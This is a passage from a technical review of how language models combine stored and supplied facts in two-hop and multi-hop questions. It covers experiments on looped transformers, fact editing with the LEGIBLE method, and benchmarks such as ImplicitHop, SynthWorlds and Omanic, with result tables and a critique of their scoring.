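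Zhang and colleagues tested this by fitting a linear formula that predicts the final layer's state from layer 5. The formula was almost exact for single facts, as expected if the upper layers only convert a finished answer. It was clearly worse for two-hop questions, because the network still had to combine the bridge with the second relation after layer 5.

Their looped network, whose upper four layers use the same weights as its lower four, can reuse the lookup it learned for written names. This works only if the bridge's hidden state resembles that of the written name, and training with shared weights encourages this resemblance. The researchers compared the bridge's state after layer 5 with the written name's state after layer 1, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two states point in the same direction. The similarity was about 0 in the ordinary network and 0.81 in the looped one.

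The repair was incomplete and worked best in the most artificial setting. The table shows the looped networks' percentage accuracy when the second fact had never served as a second hop.

| Design and training data | First fact practised | First fact unpractised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, made-up symbols | 97 | 84 |
| Llama style, made-up symbols | 83 | 54 |
| GPT-2 style, natural-language sentences | 79 | 66 |
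| Llama style, natural-language sentences | 74 | 62 |

Other results on looping are mixed. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports that networks of this type, trained from scratch, learn to combine stored facts, but only after memorizing their training examples. Running the loop more times also let them follow longer chains. *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports that plain looped transformers still fail to compose single facts. Its own design, which feeds back word embeddings as well as hidden states, reached nearly perfect accuracy on artificial tasks in far fewer training steps. These results could both hold if looping makes it possible for a network to reuse a fact but does not guarantee that it will learn to do so in training. All three papers study networks trained on artificial or specially constructed data, so they show what can go wrong in a transformer but not how often it does in commercial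 models.

### One new fact and one old fact

Balesni and colleagues ran a comparable test on released models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. They invented 693 married couples and gave one partner in each a birth city. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. The fine-tuning data contained both facts for every couple, and for 450 couples it also contained a combined question asking where the first person's spouse was born. For the other 243, the models' immediate answers to the combined question were no better than chance.

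The researchers then tried to repair the failure in Llama 3 8B, starting with the order of the layers. If facts were spread evenly through the network and order were the only obstacle, about half of all pairs would be in a workable order by chance, and accuracy would be near 50%. To remove this obstacle, they trained the marriage facts into the first 12 layers and the birth cities into the next 12, but the model still could not combine them. Finding the bridge too late, the problem described in *Hopping Too Late*, therefore cannot fully explain the failure with newly taught facts.

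Another attempt added a training signal that pushed a hidden state at layer 10 towards the name of the bridge. The model learned to produce such a state for the couples in its two-hop training examples but not for new ones, and accuracy did not improve.

The result changed when the model already knew the second fact. Llama 3 8B learned invented facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", and was then asked questions such as who created her favorite programming language. It already knew that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of the combined questions immediately. It could answer only about 65% of the second-hop questions even when the bridge, such as Scala, was named, so it managed a little under a third of what was possible.

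Balesni and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the bridge as an output and the bridge as an input. When a model learns "Russ is married to Hay", training shapes its hidden state to produce the word "Hay" as output, but the second lookup needs Hay as an input. This alone does not explain why an old second fact helps, because the model also learns "Scala" as an output. They leave that difference open. Results from the small networks suggest a possible reason. Ordinary text has probably used facts about Scala as second steps, for instance by mentioning a language's creator without naming the language, whereas no text had ever used Hay's birth city that way.

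### A word to produce and an entity to look up

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, measured this mismatch directly. The experiments use fine-tuning to replace facts the model knew with new ones. In one case, the model learns that the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia, then has to name the official language of her country of citizenship. After ordinary fine-tuning, it answered "Latvia" instead of "Latvian". In 25% to 56% of the errors on such questions, the model gave the bridge itself as the answer.

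Shi first used patching to find where in the network the second lookup takes in its bridge. Shi gave unedited models a second-hop prompt containing a description such as "the country of citizenship of [person]". The patch replaced the hidden state at the end of the description with the state the model forms for the country's name in "This is about [country]". Patching early-to-middle layers raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%, while patching late layers did not help. Writing the country's name in the prompt gave 22–34%, so a single patch recovered most of the benefit of naming the bridge. In Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, the second lookup kept using the bridge until about layer 24.

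Fine-tuning had barely changed the bridge in those layers. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5 7B, the hidden state was closer to the new country than to the old one in 23% of questions before the edit and only 38% after it. The model could state the new fact, but the second lookup often still used the old one.

Shi then repaired only the bridge in fine-tuned models by replacing that one hidden state with the original model's state for the new entity. Accuracy rose from 21–28% to about 55% in Qwen2.5 7B, and reached 35–45% in Llama 3 8B and 45–51% in Qwen3 8B. Patching in the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%, so the gain came from the content of the patch, not from disturbing the network. This is stronger evidence than back-patching because Shi did not search for the best pair of layers for each question.

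Shi's training method, LEGIBLE, builds the same repair into the weights. Let h be the edited model's hidden state at the end of "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya", and let e be the original model's state for "Latvia" in the neutral sentence. The method adds the following term to the usual training loss:

‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

The term is zero when the description produces the same state as the name. Another term keeps the states produced by descriptions of a few other people's countries unchanged. The training data contain no two-hop questions.

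The table shows percent accuracy on 213 two-hop questions. In each question, the first fact had changed, and the model had to recall the second from its original training. CaKE is an existing method that adds practice questions written by another language model.

| Model | Original facts, before editing | Ordinary fine-tuning | CaKE | LEGIBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54 | 30 | 27 | 71 |
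| Llama 3 8B | 51 | 30 | 34 | 62 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52 | 30 | 31 | 63 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 61 | 38 | 42 | 78 |

With LEGIBLE, the models combined the new facts more often than their original ones. The scoring was lenient, since it accepted the right answer anywhere in a short reply and under either of two wordings. Stricter scoring of the three smaller models lowered the rates to 45–53% with LEGIBLE and 30–37% for the original facts, so LEGIBLE still did better.

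Accuracy depended on the target of the extra term. With everything else fixed, accuracy was only 22% to 23% when Shi pulled the bridge towards the representation that makes the model output the word, and 25% to 27% when the target was the representation a word has when it first enters the network. Balesni and colleagues had used two similar targets at layer 10, which may explain why their training signal failed.

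In Shi's test with invented people and real second facts, Llama 3 8B was right 8% of the time before it had learned any of the invented facts, presumably by guessing. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 17% and LEGIBLE to 49%, compared with 67% when the prompt named the real item. Part of the 20% that Balesni and colleagues reported is therefore probably due to guessing too.

Shi concludes that the model's reasoning is intact and that fine-tuning merely stores the fact in the wrong form. This fits the study's questions, which always ended in a fact the model had known since its original training, but it does not cover questions that end in a newly taught fact. In the network that Zhang and colleagues trained, the second lookup failed even though the bridge was correct. Joining two facts seems to require that the first fact yields the bridge in a usable form and that the second fact can be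 found from that form. The two facts about Russ and Hay may have met neither requirement.

The study is also limited in scale. Its main experiments used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than frontier models have, and mostly changed one fact at a time in a separate copy of the model. The edits also damaged other knowledge. After a LEGIBLE edit, the three smaller models still correctly answered only 46% to 66% of the facts they had previously got right of the same type about other people or things. LEGIBLE did better than ordinary fine-tuning, which preserved 26% to 42%, but a company could hardly update a model with a method that loses a third or more of the neighbouring facts.

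Shi also used LEGIBLE to retrain Qwen2.5 7B on unedited facts it already knew. Accuracy rose from 75% to 89% on 203 two-hop questions whose hops the model could answer separately, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57%. Some of the facts a model learns in its original training may therefore have the same defect, though this result comes from a single small model.

### How late the ability appears in pretraining

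Patching requires access to a model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models such as GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 3 Pro. Researchers with inside access have traced at least one deployed model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 2025 work cited by Balesni and colleagues, Lindsey and colleagues found that it used both two-step pathways and shortcuts straight to the answer. Experiments on small networks suggest that failures come from too little training in using a fact as the second step, but this explanation remains untested in deployed models because outsiders do not know what those models were trained on.

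*Physics of Language Models* includes experiments that fall between the two. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch on web text prepared with quality filtering and rewriting by language models. The models had 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and saw one or two trillion tokens each. He tested them before any fine-tuning. In his birth-year puzzle, the prompt contains every fact, so it does not matter where in the network a fact is stored.

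Only the Transformers with 8 billion parameters did better than chance, and their score of about 50% includes lucky guesses among the three years. If a model solves a share x of the questions and guesses on the rest, then x + (1 − x)/3 = 0.5, which gives x = 0.25. So they probably solved about a quarter of these seven-sentence puzzles. Most of their advantage over chance disappeared when Allen-Zhu mixed in 500 tokens of unrelated text, although they could still look up a directly stated year at least 99.5% of the time.

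He also tried hybrid designs, other wordings and attributes other than birth years, but none made the skill reliable. He advises putting simple two-hop examples into the training data early, so that the network learns to handle intermediate results while it is still acquiring facts. This agrees with the small-network studies, in which a fact's ability to serve as a second step depended on practice, but he did not test the advice at this scale.

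A trillion tokens is a small amount of training data by commercial standards. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 times as much, and Gemini 3 Pro has since answered around half of a set of two-hop questions from memory without writing any steps. Allen-Zhu's runs therefore show roughly when this ability begins to emerge under one training recipe, but they don't establish a limit on how far it can develop.

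## The same questions with facts in the prompt and facts in memory

A model that misses a closed-book two-hop question may have failed to recall a fact or failed to join two facts it did recall. Putting both facts in the prompt removes the need for recall. For the *Jaws* question, one prompt would state that Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws* and that his birth year is 1946, while another would state neither. The chain of reasoning is the same in both cases, so a model that succeeds only when it sees the facts can follow the chain but has trouble working from memory. The difference between the two scores estimates the size of that trouble:

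cost of recall = accuracy with facts in the prompt − accuracy with facts in memory

The estimate is useful only if the model knows both facts. Otherwise the difference also includes errors caused by facts the model never learned. An experimenter can check for this by first asking about each hop separately, as is done when measuring the compositionality gap.

Even then, "recall" is an imprecise name for the added difficulty. When the facts are in the prompt, the name "Steven Spielberg" appears in both sentences and the network can match one to the other, but when it works from memory, it has only a hidden state that represents Spielberg. Karmim and colleagues note that failures to combine stored facts do not extend to facts in the prompt, and they argue for studying the two settings separately. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), a model reached 95% accuracy on two-hop questions with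 both facts in the prompt, but simple fine-tuning on the same kind of facts did not enable two-hop reasoning.

### A comparison from 2022

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2022) made an early version of this comparison in *Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering*. UnifiedQA answered from memory. For RAG, a system that normally searches for documents, the researchers supplied two passages per hop, the highest-ranked one that contained the answer and one that did not. They trained both models on ComplexWebQuestions, a dataset of questions built from simpler ones, and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the reference answer.

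| Percentage of questions | UnifiedQA, closed-book | RAG, with passages |
|---|---|---|
| First hop right | 32.9 | 58.7 |
| Second hop right | 49.1 | 65.1 |
| Both hops right | 21 | 41 |
| Combined question right | 33.3 | 60.3 |
| Combined question right, when both hops are right | 85 | 88 |

The passages nearly doubled accuracy on the combined questions but barely changed the compositionality gap, which was 15% without them and 12% with them. Most of the improvement came from questions where the model could now answer both hops. This suggests that the closed-book model mainly lacked access to facts.

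The comparison has two weaknesses. It changed the model as well as the location of the facts, so some of the difference may come from RAG itself. The passages also made shortcuts easier. When RAG got only the second hop right, it still answered 75% of the combined questions correctly, compared with 46% for UnifiedQA.

The small gaps also depended on training the models on combined questions. When Jiang and colleagues trained them only on single-hop questions, single-hop accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy on combined questions fell to 17.0% for UnifiedQA and 34.0% for RAG. Having the facts in the prompt did not make up for the lack of that training.

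### ImplicitHop: one to six hops

Detkov and colleagues tested the same models with the facts in the prompt and with the facts in memory. They sampled 200 chains of each length from one to six hops by random walks through Wikidata. A three-hop chain might go from a company to its founder, to the founder's father, and to the father's birth year. They tested three large open models, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Nvidia's Nemotron, with reasoning switched off, so the models had to combine the facts without writing out intermediate steps.

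The prompt condition used the invented names and sixteen decoy chains. The memory condition used only chains for which the model had correctly answered each hop on its own.

With the facts in the prompt, all three models answered every two-hop question correctly. From memory, they answered only 37% to 64% correctly. On three-hop questions, the models scored at least 94% with the facts in the prompt. On questions with four or more hops, they scored at most 12% from memory.

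The check on single facts strengthens the memory result. A six-hop chain counts only if the model knows all six facts, which favours chains about well-known people and places. Even so, the models answered 2% to 6% of these chains correctly.

Accuracy from the prompt also fell as chains grew longer:

| Hops | Kimi, facts in the prompt |
|---|---|
| 3 | 99% |
| 4 | 81% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 6 | 29% |

If Kimi made independent errors at a constant rate per hop, 99% accuracy at three hops would imply about 98% at six. Its accuracy fell much more steeply, which suggests a limit on how many links it can follow before it has to answer. DeepSeek was no better than chance by five hops, and Nemotron by six. A random pick among the ends of the 17 chains would be right about 6% of the time.

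This limit makes the difference between the two accuracies harder to interpret. At six hops, the models scored 4% to 29% with the facts in the prompt, so recall can lower accuracy by no more than 27 points. The drop looks smaller than at two hops only because the models now also fail with the facts in the prompt. The difference is most informative about recall when accuracy with the facts in the prompt is close to 100%.

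### When the prompt and memory both hold the facts

In a third condition, Detkov and colleagues gave the facts under their real names, among sixteen real decoy chains. Accuracy at six hops rose to between 36% and 71%. A model that tried each question once from the prompt and once from memory, and succeeded whenever either attempt worked, could score at most 29% + 6% = 35%, so no simple combination of the other two conditions can explain the result.

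A model might use memory to confirm or supply single links while it follows the rest in the text. It might also use loose associations to guess among the 17 possible answers listed in the prompt, since a chain that starts with a French film is more likely to end in a French city than in a Japanese one. Discarding chains with direct links in Wikidata does not remove these associations. Invented names give no such clues, so the condition with both sources may overstate how well models join facts.

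### A graph that models cannot follow for two steps

A second task in ImplicitHop shows how quickly joining facts can fail even when the prompt contains all of them. The prompt lists the connections, such as "AB-CD", in a random network of 50 to 60 points with two-letter labels. Each point has about three neighbours. The model answers questions about the points exactly one, two or three hops from a starting point. The table gives accuracy for DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron. Twelve other open models followed the same pattern.

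| Task | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name one point at that distance | 99–100% | 9–40% | 12–24% |
| Count the points at that distance | 43–69% | at most 16% | at most 16% |
| List every point at that distance | 71–100% | at most 12% | at most 12% |

When asked whether a given point was exactly three hops away, the models were right 49% to 56% of the time, close to a coin flip.

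In a network like this, roughly one point in seven is exactly two hops from the start, and about a quarter are exactly three hops away. The weakest two-hop score for naming a point is therefore no better than random guessing, and neither are any of the three-hop scores.

Yet the same three models answered every two-hop Wikidata question correctly when the facts were in the prompt. In a Wikidata chain, each relation leads to one item, so the model has a single path to follow. In the network, it has to follow several branches at once and exclude points that it can also reach in one hop. The number of hops alone is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to join facts in a prompt.

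Model size also matters. In *Physics of Language Models*, no model of up to 8 billion parameters reliably beat guessing on the two-hop birth-year puzzles, even with all the facts in the prompt. If a model cannot reliably combine two facts in its prompt, it is hard to measure how much having to recall them hurts its performance.

### SynthWorlds: the same documents under new names

ImplicitHop supplies short lists of facts, but most documents given to models are longer and less tidy. For SynthWorlds, Gu and colleagues took 161,000 connected facts from Wikidata and had a language model write them up as about 6,300 encyclopedia-style articles, in two versions. One version uses the real names. The other uses invented names, so Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, and shifts every date by 39 years. Related names change together, so if Vancouver becomes Metronis, George Vancouver, after whom the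 city is named, becomes Altheon Metronis.

Gu and colleagues then built 1,200 matched pairs of questions, each question combining two to four single-hop questions. In one pair, the first question asks for the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born, and the second asks the same about Derek Veylan. To check that the new names hid the real ones, they told a model that each renamed page described something real and asked it to guess what. They deleted every page it identified.

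Their measure is the knowledge advantage gap:

KA = P_R − P_S

Here P_R is performance with real names and P_S is performance with synthetic names. The documents and reasoning are the same in both worlds, but memory can help only in the real one. The gap therefore measures how much memory improves performance, whereas the cost of recall measures how much a model loses by relying on memory.

Gu and colleagues compared four settings, and the models wrote out their reasoning in all of them:

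- Closed-book: the model gets no documents.
- One-step retrieval: a search program fetches passages once, before the model answers.
- Interleaved retrieval: the model alternates between writing a reasoning step and searching again.
- Reading comprehension: the model gets ten documents, including every one it needs.

Each cell gives the score with real names, the score with invented names, and the gap between them. The scores are F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer.

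| Setting | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 21.6 / 0.2 / 21.4 | 19.4 / 0.6 / 18.8 | 17.1 / 1.6 / 15.5 | 21.6 / 1.8 / 19.8 |
| One-step retrieval | 49.8 / 24.4 / 25.4 | 37.3 / 17.2 / 20.1 | 41.0 / 20.2 / 20.8 | 43.5 / 22.1 / 21.5 |
| Interleaved retrieval | 54.3 / 38.1 / 16.2 | 46.8 / 38.3 / 8.5 | 30.7 / 18.4 / 12.3 | 38.3 / 23.6 / 14.7 |
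| Reading comprehension | 88.1 / 90.1 / −2.0 | 75.4 / 80.3 / −4.9 | 66.4 / 76.7 / −10.3 | 73.6 / 82.8 / −9.2 |

The near-zero closed-book scores confirm that memory doesn't help in the renamed world. Supplying every needed document raised GPT-5-mini's real-name score by 66.5 points over closed-book. This gain is the cost of recall as defined above, but an unknown part of it comes from missing facts, because Gu and colleagues did not first check which facts the model knew.

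### Why one search widens the gap

One might expect documents to make memory less important, but after a single search the gap grew for all four models, by between 1.3 and 5.3 points. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a two-hop question needs two passages, the search finds each with probability r, and the model can recall each fact with probability m. With real names, the model can get each fact from either source, which happens with probability r + (1 − r)m. With invented names, it has only the search. If the steps are independent and the model always joins the facts it has, the gap is

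[r + (1 − r)m]² − r²

With m = 0.45, this gives:

| Chance that the search finds each passage | Real names | Invented names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 20 points |
| 0.5 | 53% | 25% | 28 points |
| 0.9 | 89% | 81% | 8 points |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

Without documents, the model must recall both facts, so remembering only one does not help. When the search finds one passage, the model can answer if it remembers the other fact. For example, if a passage says that Spielberg directed *Jaws*, a model that remembers his birth year can answer without a second passage. A model reading about Caleb Ardent has no remembered fact to use. Once the search finds both passages, neither model needs memory and the difference between them disappears.

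The search also worked less well with invented names. In one-step retrieval for GPT-5-mini, the top five results contained 56.1% of the needed passages with real names and 45.0% with invented ones. The search program, HippoRAG 2, uses a language model to index the documents, and Gu and colleagues suggest that such programs may work less well on unfamiliar material. The gap between real and invented names therefore comes from finding documents as well as from answering with them.

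Interleaved retrieval helps because the model can search for the bridge once it has found the bridge's name. For GPT-5-mini, it raised the share of needed passages found in the renamed world to 52.2% and cut the gap to 16.2 points. A smaller gap can also reflect a worse system, as with gpt-oss-20b, where the gap narrowed because the real-name score fell by more than the invented-name score. Gu and colleagues report that the gpt-oss models had trouble following the prompt's format.

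Memory also helped in a task where models moved between articles by clicking links. When GPT-5-mini saw only the links on each page, it reached the target page in 50.8% of the real-name tasks and 19.8% of the renamed ones. Adding the full text of each page raised the rates to 52.3% and 30.6%. A gap remained even though the model saw equivalent text in both versions of the task, because knowing the subject helps in choosing the next link. For example, one model mentioned that Ghent is in Belgium, although this wasn't on any page it had visited.

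### When the prompt contradicts memory

A prompt can also supply one fact of a chain and leave the model to recall the other. The task is harder when the supplied fact contradicts one in the model's memory. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" The model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but keep the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

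Their main experiment asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 yes/no questions about causes, so guessing gave 50%. They also tested GPT-4o with chain of thought and after fine-tuning on 160 examples. Each prompt began with a premise of one of four types:

| Premise | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats known information | Excessive rain causes flooding. Does it cause infrastructure damage? | 90–100% |
| Adds new information | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60–75%, or about 90% after fine-tuning |
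| Contradicts known information | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand. Does it promote cactus growth? | close to 50% |
| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does excessive rain cause flooding? | high, and nearly 100% for GPT-5 |

Chain of thought did not fix the failures in the contradictory cases, and fine-tuning helped only slightly. Yamin and colleagues conclude that models often fall back on stored facts when the prompt conflicts with them.

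But the questions allow other explanations of the results. The prompt asked whether one event "logically" causes another and invited GPT-4o to extrapolate beyond the premise, so a model could reasonably answer about the real world. The cactus question also relies on a weak second fact, since many deserts have no native cacti. Some answers counted as errors may reflect a different reading of the question, and a yes/no score near 50% is not enough to tell how many.

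The researchers avoided these ambiguities by training small transformers on made-up facts. They first trained a network until it could join facts in new combinations, then fine-tuned it on questions with altered premises. The network learned to repeat the item named in the premise. This worked when the premise changed the last hop, because that item was then the answer. But the network never learned to reliably ignore irrelevant premises, although they made up a third of its training examples. When the researchers mixed altered premises into the original training instead, accuracy approached 100% on all the types. They suspect that commercial models make the opposite error and rely too much on memory, because their later training rewards factual answers, but they did not test this.

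A more ordinary conflict arises when the world changes after a model's training. In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 500 questions, such as where the spouse of the current UK prime minister was born. The questions needed four facts on average. They asked about each fact ten times and counted it as known if the model's most common answer was correct. They then put only the unknown facts in the prompt, so the model had to supply the rest from memory.

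| Model | Closed-book | With the unknown facts supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17.1% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 26.8% | 91.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.8% | 93.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.1% | 23.3% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 32.6% | 34.0% |

Qwen3 and GPT-4.1-mini could evidently combine new facts with old ones, even when the new fact replaced outdated knowledge. This result is much better than Yamin and colleagues', perhaps because the prompts presented the new facts as true rather than as assumptions. The test may also be easier than it looks, because many of the facts postdated the models' training, so the prompt probably supplied most of each chain.

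The Llama models gained almost nothing from being given the missing facts. Size does not explain this, since the 11-billion-parameter Llama did far worse than the smallest Qwen3. A supplied fact helps only if the model uses it, and Feng and colleagues found that the 11-billion-parameter model's written reasoning reflected all the required facts for only 13.2% of the questions.

Irrelevant facts also hurt some models. Feng and colleagues counted a response as correct only if the answer was right and the reasoning was consistent with every required fact. When the prompt contained the unknown facts for all 500 questions at once, the score fell from 83.6% to 22.2% for Qwen3 1.7B but stayed at 70.8% for GPT-4.1-mini.

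### Unfamiliar names

Changing the names in a prompt affects more than whether memory can help. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such changes on questions about a single document. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, wrote 12 questions for each, and made ten versions of every document with invented names, dates and numbers. Fixed rules kept the documents coherent. For example, the numbers of injured and dead still added up to the total number of casualties.

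On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names, all nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 points lower on the invented versions. The models were rarely reciting the original answer, which made up only 1.0% to 3.2% of each model's wrong answers on these invented versions. Familiar material seems to help in a more general way, perhaps by making the text easier to follow.

Tighidet and colleagues tested models on documents in which some or all of the names and numbers were invented. Accuracy was lowest when about half were invented, and it partly recovered when all were. Mentioning Spielberg alongside an invented film can lead a model to use what it knows about him, which may contradict the text.

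An effect of this size cannot explain the 36-to-63-point drop in ImplicitHop when models must recall the facts instead of reading them in the prompt. Invented names also shrink the measured drop, because they make the prompt condition harder.

### Immediate answers

Detkov and colleagues switched reasoning off in every condition, but this probably hurts answers from memory more than answers from facts in the prompt. Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of thinking on their questions to better recall, which is unnecessary when the prompt supplies the facts. Writing out the bridge also makes the second lookup easier, and Claude Opus 4.5 rarely failed to combine remembered facts when it could reason first. The gap between answering from memory and answering from the prompt in ImplicitHop therefore applies to models that must answer at once, and shouldn't be assumed to be the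 same for models that can think first.

Thinking did not remove the smaller effect of unfamiliar names. When Tighidet and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20b, its overall gap between real and invented documents was 3.1 points at low effort and 4.4 points at both medium and high. Feng and colleagues found that longer thinking reduced the accuracy of Qwen3 1.7B from 90.9% to 51.2% when the unknown facts were supplied in the prompt.

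### F1 and accuracy

ImplicitHop reports the percentage of correct answers, while SynthWorlds reports F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. If the reference answer is "University of Metrovale", the wrong answer "University of Grandvale" shares two of its three words and scores 67. An F1 of 40 therefore does not mean that a model answered 40% of the questions correctly.

F1 can also penalize a model for using what it knows. SynthWorlds lists the mother of Ferdinand I of Bulgaria as "Princess Clémentine, Princess of Koháry". A model that recognizes her might write her more familiar name, "Clémentine of Orléans", and score only 50. If the name is invented, the model can only copy the one in the document.

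This may partly explain why models in SynthWorlds did better with invented names when they had every document. Gu and colleagues attribute the result to stored knowledge that distracts models from the text. *MemoReason*, which used a language model to accept differently worded answers with the same meaning, found the opposite pattern. The two benchmarks also differ in other ways, including their documents and questions, so scoring may not fully explain the opposite results. Rescoring the SynthWorlds answers for meaning would show how much of the negative gap comes from how F1 scores names.

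## How linking facts across domains is tested

Many articles about Spielberg mention both facts behind the *Jaws* question. Some benchmarks test links between facts that a model is less likely to have seen in one text. Such questions can be cross-domain in three senses. The hops can come from different subjects, as when a question moves from a play to its author's country and then to that country's politics. The bridge can be something that belongs to no subject, such as a number, and models that had to answer immediately did far worse when the bridge was a year than when it was a country. Or the facts can be in passages written in different languages.

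Questions that span several subjects also tend to need more hops, more obscure facts and more arithmetic, so a low score on them doesn't show that linking facts across domains is itself hard.

### How Omanic builds a four-hop question

Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) designed the questions in *Omanic* to cross subjects. They started from the answers to MuSiQue's two-hop questions and looked up further facts about each answer in Wikidata5M, a large collection of Wikidata facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned those facts into new single-hop questions and merged them with the MuSiQue ones. It had to assign each new hop to one of eight domains, such as "History and Literature", and at least one hop per question had to require a calculation.

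Each question also follows one of three graphs, which fix the hops that need earlier answers. The graphs come from MuSiQue's four-hop questions:

- In a straight chain, every hop needs the answer to the one before.
- In another graph, hops 1 and 2 stand alone, hop 3 needs both answers, and hop 4 needs hop 3.
- In the graph that Omanic calls Bridge, hop 2 needs hop 1, hop 3 stands alone, and hop 4 needs hops 2 and 3.

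Gu, Tong and colleagues discarded any synthesized question that at least two of four small models answered correctly. Ten students then spent about 300 hours checking 1,172 candidates for the test set against Wikipedia, redoing the arithmetic and scoring each question from 1 to 5 on several criteria. They kept 967. One criterion counts domains:

| Score | Domains | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
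| 5 | Four or more | Every step depends on the one before, and common sense cannot replace any |
| 4 | Three | At least four logical jumps |
| 3 | At least two | At least three deep steps |
| 2 | Two | Only one or two simple jumps, or one domain is common knowledge |
| 1 | One | Facts merely stacked together |

This rubric counts domains but does not measure how far apart they are, so a step from art history to architecture scores the same as a step from chemistry to law. Gu, Tong and colleagues also do not break accuracy down by the number of domains, so their results show how well models answer mixed questions but not how much the mixing lowers accuracy.

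### The Candida question

One published example asks about the country of citizenship of the author of *Candida*. It wants the political party there whose founding came a certain number of years before 1968, and that number is how many three-member committees seven candidates can form. The four hops are:

1. The author of *Candida* is Bernard Shaw.
2. Shaw was a citizen of Ireland.
3. Seven people can form (7 × 6 × 5) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 35 different committees of three.
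4. The Irish party founded in 1968 − 35 = 1933 is Fine Gael.

The question goes from literature to nationality to combinatorics to political history. All four answer options (Fine Gael, the Labour Party, Fianna Fáil and Sinn Féin) are Irish parties, so a model that knows nothing about *Candida* can skip the first two hops, work out 1933 and pick the party founded that year. The options also hide a flaw in the second hop, since Shaw was both a British subject and an Irish citizen.

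Gu, Tong and colleagues intended the Bridge graph to block shortcuts, and they describe the calculation as depending on earlier hops. In this question, however, the committee count doesn't depend on any earlier hop. Their reviewers rated the questions 4.18 out of 5 on average for not leaking the answer, where a 4 means that a solver may be able to narrow the choice by elimination.

### Scores with and without written reasoning

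The table gives percentages of correct answers. "At once" means the prompt asked for only the answer, and "written" means it asked for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Four options, at once | Four options, written | No options, at once | No options, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2 | 70.8 | 22.9 | 27.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.4 | 73.1 | 20.7 | 14.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54.4 | 77.0 | 19.3 | 39.8 |
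| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.2 | 75.9 | 21.3 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-Max | 49.0 | 72.1 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.7 | 56.4 | 9.3 | 21.8 |

The paper's headline score is 73.1%, but Opus 4.1 scores 77.0% in the appendix. All these models are older than GPT-6 Astra, which can follow four or five hops without writing them down, so the scores probably no longer show what the best models can do.

Scores dropped without answer options, and no model in the table reached 41%. Part of the drop came from scoring, which required an exact match with the reference answer. Sonnet 4.6 did worse when it reasoned because it put its answers inside long prose. Losing clues like the four Irish parties may also have lowered scores.

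Sonnet 4.6 wrote 611 tokens on average when told to give only the answer, against 13 for GPT-5.4, so some of its "at once" answers included reasoning. Its true gain from reasoning is therefore probably larger than the table shows.

Qwen3-8B's score with answer options rose from 25.7% to 53.6% after training on 10,296 similar questions, close to its score with written reasoning. Without options, it rose only from 9.3% to 11.0%, while written reasoning took the untrained model to 21.8%. Gu, Tong and colleagues conclude that training mainly taught the model to carry information from one hop to the next. But half the training examples were multiple choice, so much of the improvement may be in choosing among options.

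### Why the last hop is the hardest

Gu, Tong and colleagues also tested each hop separately, again with four options and with earlier answers filled in where a hop needed them.

| Model | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, at once | 85.6 | 87.0 | 84.8 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.4, written | 93.8 | 95.7 | 92.7 | 79.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, at once | 90.6 | 88.3 | 87.5 | 68.5 |
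| Claude Sonnet 4.6, written | 93.6 | 95.9 | 93.4 | 80.1 |

An experimenter can supply either the correct answers to earlier hops or the model's own. Supplying the correct answers tests whether the model can do the hop itself, while supplying its own also lets earlier mistakes carry over. In the *Candida* question, for example, a model that thought Shaw was only British would have to look for a British party in hop 4. Averaged over models answering immediately, the error rate on the last hop was 28.3% with correct earlier answers and 33.0% with the models' own, so mistakes carried over from earlier hops account for only 4.7 of the 33 percentage points.

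That is less than expected. If models get each earlier hop wrong about 13% of the time, a quarter to a third of questions contain an earlier mistake. If each of those mistakes reduced the last hop to a random choice among four options, the error rate would rise by 12 to 16 points. Models may often use the options to recover, as in the *Candida* question. Questions with an early mistake may also tend to have a last hop that the model would have missed anyway.

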